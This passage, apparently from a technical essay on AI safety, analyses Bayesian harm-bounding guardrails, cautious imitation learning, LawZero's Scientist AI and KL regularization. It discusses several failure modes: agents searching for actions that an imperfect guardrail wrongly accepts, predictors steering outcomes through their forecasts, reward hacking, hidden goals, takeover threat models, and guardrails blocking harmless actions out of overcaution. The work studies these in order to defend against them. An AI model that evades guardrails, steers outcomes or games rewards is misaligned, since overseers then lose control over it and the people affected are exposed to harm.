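where the sums cover the observations that are possible under the true theory. The reciprocal therefore never rises in expectation. According to Ville's inequality, a positive quantity with this property has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price. If the price had a better chance than that of multiplying by 1/δ, an investor could expect a profit from buying the share and waiting.

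With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. For example, if its prior weight is 1/1000 and δ is 0.01, there is at least a 99% chance that its weight never falls below 1/100,000.

The harm bound follows if the guardrail keeps a long enough list of theories. It ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is on the list at every step. When it is, the highest probability of harm given by any theory on the list is at least the true probability. In the opening example, an α of 1/200 keeps all three theories, so the guardrail reports the highest risk any of them gives, which is 100%.

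(Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that needs no list. It divides the largest product of weight and harm by δ times the true theory's prior weight. With a prior weight of 1/1000 and a δ of 1/100, the bound in the example is 4,500, which is useless as a limit on a probability.)

Setting α requires a guess at the prior weight of an unknown theory, and a safe guess can make the guardrail useless. Suppose a theory copies the true one but adds that one particular action will be a disaster. If the addition takes 50 bits to state, a simplicity prior gives the copy 2⁻⁵⁰ times the true theory's weight, and this ratio stays the same until somebody takes the action. If the true theory has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, α must be smaller than that. Once the true theory has most of the posterior weight, the copy still has far more weight than α requires, so it stays on the list and the guardrail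 blocks the action. Similar copies would block almost all other actions. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior could help.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either on or off, and a hidden list determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of listed features it has on, and each pull adds random noise with variance 1. The agent starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible lists and favors arms that it expects to give high rewards. If a single reward exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. Seeking high rewards therefore increases the risk of an explosion, much as pursuing profit can conflict with safety.

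Each episode lasted at most 25 pulls, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail at several rejection thresholds. For comparison, they included a guardrail that used the ordinary posterior average and one that used the true theory, which would be unavailable in practice.

The cheating guardrail almost eliminated deaths at low thresholds, but deaths were frequent when it allowed any action with up to a 10% risk. Even a perfect estimate of each action's risk doesn't limit the total risk over many actions. Twenty-five pulls with a 10% risk each would end in an explosion 93% of the time.

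The guardrail with a list depended strongly on α. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so there were few deaths and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. With values in between, it performed much like the posterior average, though sometimes with both lower reward and more deaths. The rule for independent data was about as conservative as the list with a low α, even though the data here were not independent.

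In a separate test without explosions, the list's estimate was at or above the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees. But each theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing when α is above about 0.001. For actions with a true risk of 50%, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. The good overall record came from less dangerous actions, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

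The experiment shows that caution can greatly reduce performance even when there are only 1,024 candidate theories and the posterior can be calculated exactly. It doesn't test misspecification, because the true theory was always among the candidates. In a post also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Matt MacDermott, who co-wrote the paper, agrees that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part. He describes the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

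### An imitator that asks for help

The same mechanism can limit what an imitator does. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, consider a system that learns to act like a human demonstrator in a world that never restarts, where one mistake can change everything that follows. Earlier theory assumed that the learner could practice in repeated episodes, like a self-driving car that gets a replacement after every crash.

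The imitator keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator and makes a list of top models by the same rule as the guardrail. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any model on the list assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose. For example, if one model gives two actions probabilities of 60% and 40%, and another gives them 50% and 50%, the imitator takes the first action with probability 50%, takes the second with probability 40%, and asks the demonstrator 10% of the time.

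If the true model is on the list, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action on its own than the demonstrator is to choose it, so it gives zero probability to any action the demonstrator would never take. An ordinary imitator trained on log loss lacks this protection.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. They also show that requests for help become rarer, because the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is finite. This matters for safety as well as convenience, because the imitator's history resembles the demonstrator's only if the chance of asking, θ, shrinks. Since the demonstrator chooses some of the actions, an action's total probability at each step is at most 1 + θ times what it would be if the demonstrator always acted, and these factors multiply over time.

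The last theorem covers whole sequences of events. If the true model stays on the list of plausible models, and the world responds to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it, then an event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in control is also unlikely with the imitator in control. However, the bound is very weak. With two actions, a prior weight of 1/10 on the true model and an α of 1/100, its single-step version falls below 1 only if the demonstrator would cause the event with probability below about 10⁻³⁴⁶.

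The imitator did much better in a toy example about a travel agency. A demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients by choosing four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The class contains 531,441 models of her choices, and a client quits if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4% of recommendations, and no client quit. At step 1,000 of one run, the top models gave a certain combination of features probabilities from 11% to 44%, so the imitator chose it with probability 11%.

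When Michael Cohen presented the work in a 2021 post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the imitator might need to ask too many questions. Suppose there are N models and N decisions. On one decision, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single wrong model predicts something other than the right action. The imitator can't tell these cases apart in advance, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions can therefore grow in proportion to 1/w, and Christiano thought w was probably below 2 to the power −10¹⁴ for a correct model of a human.

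Cohen accepted that the worst case is at least this bad but considered it unrealistic, because most wrong models would fail quickly on ordinary data, which would raise the true model's weight. Vanessa Kosoy sketched a version in which the number of questions depends mainly on the ratio of the dangerous models' total prior weight to the true model's. Christiano replied that this ratio might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, and that running enough hypotheses to compare them could take a great deal of computation.

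An imitator is also no more capable than its demonstrator. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter had earlier applied the same kind of caution to a reward-seeking agent. They prove that this agent at least approaches its mentor's performance while asking for help less and less. They also hope it would significantly outperform some mentors, but they support this only with informal arguments and a toy example.

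### Is good imitation enough?

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) gives a broader argument that doesn't require the imitator to ask for help. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human. Since an advanced imitator will probably imitate well, it probably won't take control and allow extinction.

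This is a limit argument, and most of the paper defends it against six arguments that an imitator could become dangerous anyway. One, from David Krueger, is that "achieve X optimally" is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler one. Cohen and Hutter reply that a model has to explain all the data, and that a model that acts like a human in most situations and like a perfect optimizer in a few is more complicated than one that always acts like a human.

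Another argument, which they attribute to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that predicting human planning requires a planning subroutine, which might then plan to take over. They answer that a subroutine's plan is only a set of values in memory unless something carries it out. A third argument is that a hidden agent inside the network might imitate well during training to protect its own goals. In their view, such an agent would contribute nothing to accuracy beyond approving the output of the part that does the imitating, so further training would gradually remove it.

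Grilo (2024) shared an earlier version of *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* on the EA Forum, where it drew two main criticisms. Matthew Barnett agreed with the conclusion but not the argument. He wrote that humans have never taken control of the world because they lacked the ability, so there is no evidence about what they would do if they had it. Grilo answered that few people would pursue that much power, and that a good imitator would share most people's restraint. Barnett doubted this and said he would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten wanted to acquire ten trillion dollars without broad consent. Geoffrey Miller, the other critic, pointed out that some people want mass death and that someone could train an imitator on them. Grilo thought groups that would do this were unlikely to train the most capable models.

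Barnett's point is also a problem for the step from good imitation to safe imitation. A position of enormous power is very far from ordinary training data. An imitator that had learned the true distribution of human behavior would act as a human would even there, for better or worse, but a misspecified one could match humans closely on average and still act unlike any human in that position. Misspecification also weakens the reply to Krueger, because the model class may not contain the simple model that always acts like a human.

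The argument still has some force, because steps toward taking over the world would probably include many actions in fairly ordinary situations, where good average imitation does constrain behavior. But the paper's conclusion applies only to imitation. It doesn't cover long-term planning agents trained by reinforcement learning, which Cohen and Hutter consider far more dangerous, or agents that pursue reward while staying close to an imitator, an approach that Cohen and colleagues criticize in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*.

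### When the class omits the truth

Bengio and colleagues state that their bounds depend on the true theory having positive prior weight. They add that if it has none, the posterior for independent data still concentrates on the KL-closest theories. The harm bound, however, does not carry over. Repeating the proof with a KL-closest theory in place of the true one shows only that the reported risk is at least what that theory predicts, and the theory can be wrong about the harm.

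Suppose a guardrail protects a chemical plant whose sensors record temperature and pressure but not corrosion. Theory A predicts the sensor readings well but leaves out corrosion. Theory B includes corrosion but predicts the readings slightly less well. Its log loss is higher by an average of 0.03 nats per observation, which means it typically gives each reading about 3% less probability than A does. Neither theory is exactly true. An operator proposes to raise the pressure. The true chance that this bursts a pipe is 50%, compared with 40% under B and 0.01% under A.

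If the theories start with equal weights, then after 1,000 observations A typically outweighs B by a factor of e³⁰, or about ten trillion. The first rule's product is about 0.0001 for A and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ for B, so it selects A and gives a risk of 0.01%. A list with an α of one in a million drops B after about 460 observations and then gives the same risk. A smaller α would only delay B's removal, because B's disadvantage keeps growing. The posterior average is also about 0.01%, so the cautious rules no longer offer extra protection.

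The general proof fails because μ(z) no longer cancels. Each step multiplies the reciprocal of B's weight by ξ(z)/B(z), but the average is still over the true probabilities μ(z), so the expected value of this factor can exceed 1 at every step.

Faulty records can cause the same problem in a class of theories that seemed to contain the true one. Bengio and colleagues consider one theory about when harm occurs and another about when the system records harm. The two make identical predictions while the records are correct, so their relative weights don't change. The first time harm goes unrecorded, the data no longer come from the first theory, and its weight can fall sharply. If α is small enough to have kept both theories on the list until then, the guardrail has a chance to prevent the first case of tampering, provided tampering counts as harm under the first theory.

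The imitator has a similar weakness. If the only model that predicts one of the demonstrator's refusals is slightly worse at predicting her routine choices, it drops off the list. The remaining models may then all predict the action that she would refuse, in which case the imitator takes it without asking. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the class contains a true model is infeasible in many contexts. They hope that if the best approximation to the demonstrator rarely causes a bad event, the imitator will also rarely cause it.

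The model that is best by log loss, which is the KL-closest one, can badly misestimate the probability of an event even when another model in the class estimates it well. Suppose a demonstrator handles 10,000 requests a year. In 96% of years she approves each request with probability 1/2, and in the other 4% she approves everything. Each model in the class uses a single approval probability for all years, and the KL-closest model uses 52%, her long-run average. If her budget covers 5,100 approvals a year, she exceeds it in about 6% of years. A model that approves each request with probability 1/2 would exceed it in about 2% of years, but the KL-closest model would exceed it in about 98%.

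Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study this effect in general in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. If the model class contains the demonstrator, training on log loss gives a whole-sequence error that need not grow with sequence length. Otherwise, the squared error can grow in proportion to the length, up to its maximum, even if some model in the class has a small error at every length. They prove that every training objective that sums per-token losses has this growth in the worst case. Another method can avoid the growth with enough data, but requires an impractical amount of computation. For one simple class of models, they show under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can do much better than the token-by-token methods.

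### A weaker condition that restores the bound

The harm bound only requires that at least one theory on the list doesn't understate the risk of the proposed action. That theory can be wrong about everything else, as long as it predicts the data well enough to stay on the list.

We can state this requirement exactly. Let s be a theory with prior weight w, and let R be its total log loss minus that of the Bayesian mixture. By Bayes' rule, its posterior weight is

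w · e^(−R).

If R never exceeds some constant c, the weight of s never falls below w · e^(−c), so s stays on the list for any α below that bound. If s also assigns the proposed action at least its true probability of harm, the highest estimate on the list is at least that probability too. The original theorem is the special case where s is the true theory, which never understates the risk and whose R, with probability at least 1 − δ, never exceeds ln(1/δ).

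Theory B fails this test because its R grows by about 0.03 nats with every observation. Over a limited period, a slightly worse fit may be acceptable. If a cautious theory fit worse by only 0.00001 nats per observation, R would be about 10 after a million observations, and an α below w/22,000 would usually be small enough.

However, fitting as well as its rivals on average does not guarantee that a model stays on the list. When two models are equally wrong, like the coins with biases of 0.3 and 0.7, each one's weight sometimes falls close to zero. If only one of them predicted a hazard, any list with a fixed α would sometimes omit that model.

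Different theories can provide the warning for different actions, so no single theory has to cover every hazard. As related future work, Bengio and colleagues suggest deriving bounds from partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong. They say this might remove the need for a single theory that describes everything correctly.

Developers can estimate R from data, at least for theories simple enough to compute. They can't check in the same way whether any theory in the class assigns enough probability to a harm that has never occurred or that no sensor records. Whether one does depends on which hazards the designers included in the class. The later Scientist AI proposal by Bengio and colleagues also leaves open whether its posterior accounts for the real hazards.

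## The honest posterior as a training target

Scientist AI is a design for an AI system whose central component, the Predictor, only estimates how probable statements are. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues first described it in 2025. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which they published in July 2026 with LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Bengio leads, contains their fullest safety argument. They try to show only that training would be very unlikely to give the Predictor harmful goals of its own. They fear that today's language models acquire such goals from imitating people, who have drives like self-preservation, and from training that rewards answers for their effect on human raters.

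### Facts and claims

Before training, a step called contextualization records direct measurements, program outputs and proved theorems as facts. It records nearly everything else as a claim that someone made, with the source and date attached. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward enters the dataset as the true statement that the society made this claim in 2025. This leaves the truth of the claim itself open for the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for this step but no finished algorithm.

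The Predictor Q takes a statement y and a context x and returns a probability, Q(y | x). Its target is the posterior

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n records and P₀ is the prior. The hypotheses are causal models, which are programs that determine whether each statement is true from the truth of other statements and some random noise. Shorter programs get more prior weight.

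Most questions of interest have no recorded facts to learn from. A component called the Explainer therefore proposes unobserved statements that might account for a record. If the record is that someone claimed X, one of the proposals must be that X is true. The Predictor assigns that statement a probability, and training adjusts the probability according to how well the statement helps explain the records. The Predictor is supposed to estimate whether a chemical is toxic, rather than what a person would write about its toxicity, as a language model does.

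The surrounding software also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it gets the Predictor's estimates of the probability of a specified harm with and without the release. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)) where p is the probability of harm, by a set threshold or more. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing the figure would raise the log-odds by about 3.7, and the software would presumably withhold it.

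### No stake in the outcome

The central requirement is consequence-invariance, which informally means that training must never reward or select a predictor because of what its answers would cause. The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. But if developers later observe what an answer caused, they can use that observation only as an ordinary record in the dataset for a new training run.

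The formal definition is a symmetry. Take all possible worlds and relabel them in a way that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probability of every event. Swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss next year, along with everything the toss would cause, is such a relabeling. Call it σ. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every σ and every query,

Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x).

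It then can't favor one of two futures that differ only by such a swap.

The proof that the posterior has this property takes a few lines. By the definition of conditional probability,

Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy and σx and Dₙ) / P₀(σx and Dₙ).

σ leaves the data unchanged because they lie in the past, so we can replace Dₙ with σDₙ. The numerator is then the prior probability of the relabeled version of "y and x and Dₙ", which equals the prior probability of the original event because σ preserves prior probabilities. The same holds for the denominator, so the ratio is Pₙ(y | x).

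This proof doesn't use the true distribution, so the result holds even if every model in the class is false. For the same reason, the result implies nothing about accuracy. For example, a predictor that answers 50% to every question is also consequence-invariant.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the property with a point that moves one step left or right at a time. The point moves right with whatever probability the predictor announces, as long as this is between 1/4 and 3/4. A predictor could steer the point to position 10 by announcing 3/4 whenever the point is left of 10 and 1/4 whenever it is right of 10, and every announcement would be correct. Invariance under a mirror image prevents this. A predictor that announces 3/4 at position 5 must announce 1/4 at position −5, which pushes the point away from 10. But invariance still allows the predictor to steer the point toward 0 from both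 sides, because that strategy is its own mirror image.

The protection therefore depends on the prior's symmetries. If the prior treats two futures as unequal, rightly or wrongly, no relabeling swaps them. A real network will also make asymmetric errors, so the authors require symmetry only of the training process and its objective. They admit that even this is hard to verify from a network's behavior.

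### Counting dangerous predictors

No real network will match the posterior exactly, so the main theorem concerns the imperfect predictors that arise during training. Let J be the training loss, which must be zero for the posterior and positive for every other predictor. Divide the range of possible losses into narrow bands, and let H be a harmful event. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail for the whole deployment raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit A, compared with never answering.

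Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band when the network's weights are random. Let C be the most that training multiplies this share within any band. Then at every step of training,

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C · R.

This holds because the dangerous share within each band is at most C · R. The overall probability is an average of these shares, weighted by how often training lands in each band, so it is also at most C · R. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

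The theorem has little content until someone shows that C and R are small, and the authors say that neither can be computed directly in practice. They argue that R is small because serious harm would require many errors that fit together. In their example, a mental-health chatbot severely harms 100 users, each through 100 crucial replies that a guardrail wrongly accepts. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000). An appendix treats an idealized case in which predictors with equal loss are spread evenly in all directions around the posterior. If there are a million directions, 100 of them matter for the harm, and danger requires 1% of the squared error to fall in those 100, the appendix's formula gives a dangerous share below e^(−18,000).

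These numbers are tiny because they are calculated as if errors were unrelated. But if 1% of predictors share the mistaken idea that flattering a lonely user is harmless, and this idea causes all 10,000 errors, then 1% of predictors make all of them. The authors note that their theorem doesn't assume independence, and that the appendix's estimate can fail if harmful errors lie in directions where predictors with equal loss vary widely. Errors can share a cause when the network is misspecified. A network too small to represent the posterior may leave out some factor entirely, which would distort its answers to every question involving that factor.

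R is also hard to measure. Random networks almost never predict well, so sampling them would reveal very little about the low-loss bands where a trained network ends up.

The case for a small C depends on consequence-invariance. If training receives no signal about consequences, it can favor dangerous predictors only through accidental correlations with things it does respond to, such as gradients. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes that C is finite and doesn't show that it is small. For example, a shortcut that happens to cause harmful errors might be easy to learn, and training could then favor it without any signal about harm.

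### "Safety in the limit"

For readers who doubt the assumption about C, an appendix called "Safety in the limit" offers a simpler result:

1. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior.
2. The posterior, used behind its guardrail, raises the log-odds of harm by at most A.
3. So in the limit, the guarded Predictor also raises them by at most A.

This is a limit argument, so applying it to real systems requires care. A guardrail makes yes-or-no decisions. If the posterior puts a risk barely above the threshold and the network puts it barely below, the guardrail will release an answer that it would have withheld using the posterior. A safety margin can handle such cases when the network's error is small. However, the paper's convergence assumption weights queries by how often they occur in deployment, and the authors acknowledge that the Predictor may still be overconfident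 on rare queries after any finite amount of training. An error on one such query could make a deployment unsafe.

The authors call Step 2 guardrail adequacy and treat it as an extra assumption that someone must check for each deployment. Many answers that each pass the guardrail could add up to a large risk, as repeated pulls did in the 2024 slot-machine experiment.

The loss-band theorem needs this assumption too, though its proof doesn't mention it. If the guarded posterior were dangerous, predictors close enough to it would generally be dangerous as well. R would then be close to 1 in a narrow band near zero loss, and the bound would be useless.

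### Where the argument needs the truth

Requirement 3.11 of the paper is that the class contains at least one correct causal model. A model is correct if the prior, conditioned on that model, equals the true distribution P*. Every model has positive prior weight, so this is the usual realizability assumption.

Bengio and colleagues defend the requirement by arguing that their language is general enough to express every known scientific model. They note that their models can use natural language, mathematics and code of any length, and they appeal to the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a simple kind of computer can carry out any step-by-step calculation.

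This shows that the class is very large, which makes a close approximation to the truth more likely, but it doesn't show that the class contains the truth. Known scientific models are approximations, and the Church–Turing thesis concerns what procedures can calculate, not whether the world is computable. The causal models also have no equations for which statements end up in the dataset, so the prior has to supply that part. Even a perfect account of the world therefore counts as correct only if the prior is exactly right about what people choose to record.

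No proof in the paper cites Requirement 3.11, and the invariance proof and the loss-band theorem work without it. Even the paper's definition of an accurate predictor makes no reference to the truth. It requires the Predictor to approach the posterior, to allow for the intended meaning of each query, and to be confident only where the posterior is, with exceptions becoming vanishingly rare.

The truth does enter a proposition about statements that the data can settle. Its proof relies on the posterior converging, with true probability 1, as the dataset grows. The stated reason is that the data are informative, but the paper defines informative data using the prior's probabilities. Something has to connect these to the true ones, and Requirement 3.11 would do so. By the inequality behind Hutter's bound, if a correct model has prior weight w, then for every event E,

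P₀(E) ≥ w · P*(E).

Anything with prior probability zero, such as a failure to converge, then has true probability zero too.

When none of the models is correct, the posterior may never settle on one, even if the prior gives probability 1 that it will. This happens when the models are coins with heads probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 and the true coin is fair. The accuracy claims therefore depend on realizability wherever "accurate" means close to the truth.

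### Hazards that the posterior underrates

The theorem measures danger with the posterior's own probabilities. Bengio and colleagues see this as an advantage, because making the Predictor safe in deployment becomes the optimization problem of bringing Q close enough to Pₙ. They state that their theorems don't establish whether Pₙ adequately captures the relevant hazards.

A posterior that misses a hazard can easily satisfy guardrail adequacy as the paper defines it. In the chemical plant example, the sensors don't measure corrosion, and the posterior settles on a theory that leaves it out. An operator will raise the pressure if the Predictor releases a certain answer. If the theory puts the chance of a burst pipe at 0.01% whether or not the pressure rises, the estimated increase in log-odds is zero, so the guardrail releases the answer, and adequacy holds for any limit A. If the higher pressure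 in fact raises the chance from 0.01% to 50%, the true increase is 9.2. A network that matched the posterior perfectly would then have zero loss and count as safe, even though its answer would lead to a burst pipe half the time.

To rule this out, the adequacy condition would have to measure harm with P* instead of Pₙ. Most of the safety case would then rest on that condition, which more computation can't guarantee. Realizability would help but wouldn't be enough, since even a class that contains the truth can produce a poor posterior from limited data. The guardrail also relies on the posterior average, so a theory that correctly predicts harm counts only in proportion to its posterior weight. The 2024 harm bounds instead rely on cautious theories that the data still support.

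The paper excludes harm from "honest but uncoordinated mistakes" that come from too little data or computation. Errors that come from leaving a cause out of the model don't fit this description well. A posterior that omits corrosion will be wrong in the same direction about every pipe, so its mistakes can add up to a disaster that nothing was aiming for. The theorem can't be used to detect these mistakes, because it covers departures from the posterior and the mistakes are in the posterior itself.

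Misspecification weakens the argument about hidden goals much less. If C and R are small, training is unlikely to produce a predictor whose departures from the posterior combine to cause harm, as defined by the posterior. This holds whether or not the posterior is accurate.

### Replies on approximation

The authors answer two versions of the objection that exact posteriors are intractable and data are finite. On accuracy, they say their guarantees hold only in the limit and improve with resources, and they recommend conservative margins in the meantime. For example, if the Predictor is within two percentage points of the posterior and the highest acceptable risk is 5%, the software should release an answer only when the estimated risk is below 3%. When the approximation error may be large, the software should abstain.

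On safety, they reply that approximation errors don't by themselves give the Predictor a reason to steer the world. The errors result in higher loss or greater uncertainty, and they cause the kind of harm at issue only if they form a coordinated pattern.

Both replies deal reasonably with the gap between the network and the posterior, if developers can estimate its size, but neither addresses the gap between the posterior and the truth. No practical margin would raise the plant's estimate from 0.01% to 50%. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that where the data contain too little information, the Predictor would fail by giving probabilities far from 0 and 1. Failing that way would be safe, but a misspecified posterior can also become almost certain of something false.

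### Outside criticism

In that interview, Rob Wiblin asked whether a system that learns what "true" means from mathematics, code and the hard sciences would apply it correctly to psychology or politics. Bengio replied that the Explainer must consider whether each claim is true, and that theories about the actual world predict better than theories about what people say. The system would also check whether its explanations are consistent with one another.

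This reply is weakest when many sources share an error. Suppose a thousand articles say a dam is sound because they all rely on one faulty inspection report. The hypothesis "the report says the dam is sound" explains the articles better than "the dam is sound", since the dam's real condition affected none of them. A network could therefore learn to treat the official view as fact. Independent evidence, such as measurements of leaks, would correct this, but little of it exists for some questions.

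Alignment researchers use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the general problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true when its training data mostly show what people say. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that Scientist AI could withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the network may hold beliefs it can't express as statements, but argues that hidden beliefs are dangerous only if they produce coordinated errors, so the argument again depends on the sizes of C and R.

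Other critics doubt that a system can learn what causes what without acting in the world. Hospital records might show that patients on a drug die more often, either because the drug is harmful or because doctors give it to the sickest patients. If both explanations fit every record equally well, more records of the same kind won't show which is correct. But the dataset can include experiments, and Bengio also wants to train on records of what happened when various agents acted. Where the ambiguity remains, the guardrail can still account for the possible harm by averaging over both explanations.

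A more serious difficulty is that the guardrail's first users may attach it to agents that search for actions it wrongly accepts. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a tool that attaches to existing models, which may include agents trained to reach goals. If the guardrail is wrong about only one harmful action in a million, an agent that considers ten million harmful actions will find about ten that pass. Bengio agreed in the interview that a policy trained to defeat an imperfect guardrail will always find a way past it. His remedy is to train the agent and the guardrail as a single network, and to keep the agent away from actions where the guardrail is unsure. That isn't possible when the guardrail is added to another company's agent, and it would also miss errors about which a misspecified guardrail is confident.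 The 2026 paper's guarantees cover neither adversarial queries nor agents built on the Predictor.

*AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system and recommends supplementing the Predictor with partly independent controls. This is the best available answer to a blind spot in the posterior, as long as the other controls don't have the same blind spot. At the chemical plant, a yearly inspection for corrosion would help more than a second predictor trained on the same sensor data.

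Wiblin also reports the criticism that Scientist AI may arrive too late, because the leading models improve quickly and are expensive to match. Bengio answers that the design can use the same kinds of networks and the same raw text as current models, with a different objective and data format. But the guarantees require training from scratch, which would cost billions of dollars at full scale, and LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy. Fine-tuning an existing model would be cheaper, and Bengio expects it to improve honesty, but he says it would lose the mathematical guarantees.

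### Evidence so far

LawZero appears not to have published a test of a trained Scientist AI Predictor by late 2026. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the July paper, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions and mentions experiments to test them.

Bengio described two kinds of experiment in the interview. One would train models with fewer than about ten billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other would fine-tune a larger model and measure whether deception falls as training continues. In early work, most of the open models that LawZero tried scored worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, which Bengio attributes to their having overfitted the benchmarks. The drop in scores makes it hard to tell whether the new objective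 reduces capability.

The closest published experiment is the 2024 slot-machine test, which used exact posteriors and included the true theory. LawZero researchers have also studied whether existing language models, rather than the Predictor, can detect noise in their own internal activity, an ability that might let a model distinguish training from use.

The July paper suggests checking whether the Predictor's answers stay the same when someone paraphrases or translates a question, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X". It also suggests searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, though a search that found none wouldn't prove it. These tests could expose a network that misinterprets its queries or departs from the posterior. To find a hazard that the posterior itself underestimates, researchers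 would have to compare its risk estimates with actual outcomes, including in cases where the training data omit the cause of the harm.

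## Arguments that an ideal predictor is dangerous

Two well-known arguments conclude that a predictor could become more dangerous as it approaches the Bayesian ideal. Cohen and colleagues (2024) argue that an ideal imitator of humans would be a poor safeguard for an agent that seeks reward. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that the prior behind Solomonoff induction gives weight to programs containing agents who want to manipulate anyone relying on its predictions. Both arguments assume a hypothesis class containing all programs, but real predictors have a smaller class that probably doesn't include the truth.

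### A penalty for leaving the base model

When developers apply reinforcement learning to a pretrained language model, the reward measures what they want only imperfectly, so heavy optimization can lead to reward hacking, in which outputs score well without being good. A common safeguard is KL regularization, which penalizes the agent for straying from the original predictor, called the base model. The agent π maximizes

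average reward − β · KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the base model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence averages over the agent's own outputs, so the agent pays heavily for producing anything that the base model considers very improbable.

The policy that maximizes this expression is

π*(x) = π₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z,

where r(x) is the reward for output x and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and e^(r(x)/β) as the likelihood. The expression to maximize also equals β ln Z − β · KL(π, π*), so the agent does better the closer it gets to this posterior.

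Some alignment researchers value the penalty because it limits the reward to reweighting outputs that are already plausible under a predictor of human text. Others see it mainly as a way to stop the agent from changing too fast for the reward measure to stay reliable.

Suppose the base model gives a harmful answer a probability of one in a million, and the answer earns 10β more reward than the harmless alternative. The extra reward multiplies the harmful answer's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises its probability to about 2%. With a difference of 20β, the probability is 99.8%. If the base model had given the answer zero probability, no reward could raise it.

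The safeguard therefore works only as well as the base model estimates very small probabilities. If a careful person would give the harmful answer once in a billion cases, but the base model assigns it a probability of one in a million, the agent's odds of giving it are a thousand times too high. Yet correcting this error would lower the base model's expected log loss by only about a millionth of a nat.

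Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models used KL regularization. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) still describes the method as widely adopted. However, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent projects, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, leave it out.

### Close to the imitator, far from the person

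KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, which for ordinary distances means that two towns each within a mile of a third are within two miles of each other. In the earlier example, the trusted person never takes a certain action, and the imitator takes it once in a thousand times. The person's divergence from the imitator is tiny, and an agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but the agent's divergence from the person is infinite. Cohen and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the first two divergences are.

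Using another measure of closeness would not necessarily help. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues show that if a limit on this distance replaces the KL limit, only actions that maximize expected reward become more probable, even when the base model is a perfect copy of the trusted person. With a limit of 5%, an agent could shift nearly 5% of its probability to a course of action that no human would ever take. A KL limit at least rules out actions to which the base model gives zero probability.

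### After an unprecedented event

In the example above, the agent misbehaves only one time in a thousand. But Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows that an agent can permanently behave very differently from any human while staying close to an ideal imitator.

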